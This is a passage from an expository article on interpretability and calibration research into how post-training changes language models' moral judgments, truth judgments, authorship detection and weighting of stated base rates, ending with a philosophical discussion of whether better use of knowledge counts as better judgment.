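The attention heads' relative contributions to judgments were similar before and after instruction tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across the seven models. They differed more between moral judgments and other judgments, such as those about manners, with a correlation of 0.76 in the smallest Llama model.

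Instruction tuning changed the size of the effects. Their total fell by 48% in the smallest Llama model and by less in four others, but rose by 13% and 20% in the two largest Qwen models. A smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean weaker moral judgment, because the verdict depends on the probability of particular words, and an instruction-tuned model may be less likely to continue a phrase with "wrong". The researchers also tested the instruction-tuned models without their usual chat format, which may have hidden some of what the tuning changed.

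The heads are not specific to moral judgments either. With "morally" in the prompt, they accounted for the same share of the effect for moral judgments as for judgments about prudence, manners, design and evidence (a ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07). They do matter for moral verdicts in more realistic cases, since removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in the ETHICS benchmark by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for randomly chosen heads.

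These results count against the idea that instruction tuning creates new mechanisms for moral judgment. But the pairs test choices that a base model can already distinguish, such as comforting a child, which is better, and mocking one. They can't show whether training changed how a model weighs considerations that both matter, such as a promise of silence and the safety of children on a school bus.

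### When post-training repairs an answer

Laubrock's comparison of probes and answers shows how much post-training corrected in each model. The models judged negated statements, such as the true statement "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Laubrock measured sensitivity (d′) from each model's relative preference for "True" over "False". The highest measurable value was 4.54, which the probes reached in all six base models.

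| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 answered "False" almost every time, with criteria of 3.0 and 2.6. A different criterion would have changed those answers but not how the models ranked true statements relative to false ones. Apertus's negative value means its preference for "True" was usually stronger for the false statement in a pair. Supervised fine-tuning produced the improvement in both models. The base results for the two Gemma models are less reliable because those models put most of their probability on words other than "True" and "False".

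Post-training changed the answers much less on plain statements about assorted facts. OLMo 2's sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 1.84, and a probe of the base model reached only 2.15. The base model's answers already reflected most of what it represented, so post-training had little room to improve them.

Laubrock found that fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represented negated statements, not only how its answers used that representation. He copied the fine-tuned model's internal states for the words of each statement into the base model, at layer 12 of 32, and left everything else unchanged. This alone produced 82% of the improvement, so the base model's later layers could already use the new representation. In Apertus, the same procedure produced at most 23%, and most of the change was in the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer.

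When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts, post-training lowered sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons, and by 0.34 on average. Putting sixteen labeled examples in the prompt often helped, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons. The training data may explain the difference between the two tasks, since OLMo 2's fine-tuning data included 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but Laubrock found no requests to judge who wrote a text.

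His experiment adding authorship judgments to the training data supports this explanation. Sensitivity on unseen news texts reached 4.28 after training with correct labels, but was 0.13 after training on the same texts with random labels. The model needed correct answers to learn from, because practice with the question and its format was not enough.

### Too little and too much weight on a stated base rate

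Judgment also includes giving the right weight to background information. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. By Bayes' rule, this difference should shift the log-odds of "AI" for every text by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. For a text that gives no clue to its author, the probability that an AI wrote it should rise from 20% to 80%. Centered on 50%, the smallest of these shifts would raise it from about 48% to 52%, and the largest from 0.4% to 99.6%. The sixth model, OLMo 3 Think, barely changed and remained below the ideal.

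Post-trained models overreacted partly because they gave more extreme log-odds in general. Relative to how much their judgments varied between texts, post-training increased the weight of the base rate in most models but not all. The wording also affected the
size of the shift, which fell from 10.65 to 5.61 for Gemma 3 4B when the sentence gave the same information but mentioned the human share first.

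Laubrock speculates that post-trained models treat the sentence as a hint about the expected answer rather than as evidence to combine with the text. This would fit other effects of instruction training, such as choosing a wrong option because the prompt asks for one. If so, when a user mentions that most such dogs need 50 mg, the model would repeat that figure with too much confidence.

### Whether better use counts as better judgment

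Results like these support the skeptical argument that post-training doesn't improve a model's judgment. On this view, if a probe can read the right answer from the base model, the model already had the ability, and post-training only made the model use it in its answers. The same argument applies to confidence, since agreement among a base model's answers often separates right answers from wrong ones well.

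But the argument uses a very loose standard for having an ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that a model's internal states preserve all the information in the text it reads, so some classifier could recover anything the text determines. The text itself would also have the ability by that standard.

A probe may detect information that plays no part in the model's answers. Copying internal states between models is stronger evidence because it shows that changing those states changes the answer.

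Judgment normally includes using what one knows. A vet who knows that a drug's dose depends on weight, but prescribes it for a dog without asking the dog's weight, has shown poor judgment. If training leads the vet to ask, the vet's judgment has improved, even though the vet has learned nothing new about medicine. The same standard should apply to a model that starts asking the dog's owner for the missing weight. A separate selector trained to decide which of a model's answers to show can also improve the whole system's judgment without adding to the model's knowledge.

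The skeptic is right that such a gain has limits, as the small change on plain factual statements showed.

The skeptic's claim is difficult even to test on hard moral cases, because a probe needs labeled examples and there are no agreed labels for whether the friend should report the school-bus driver. Researchers could instead train probes on expert ratings of individual arguments, such as those that Cooper and colleagues collected, and compare a base model with its post-trained version. This would show whether the base model could already tell a good objection from a bad one, but not whether it would give the objection the right weight in its advice.
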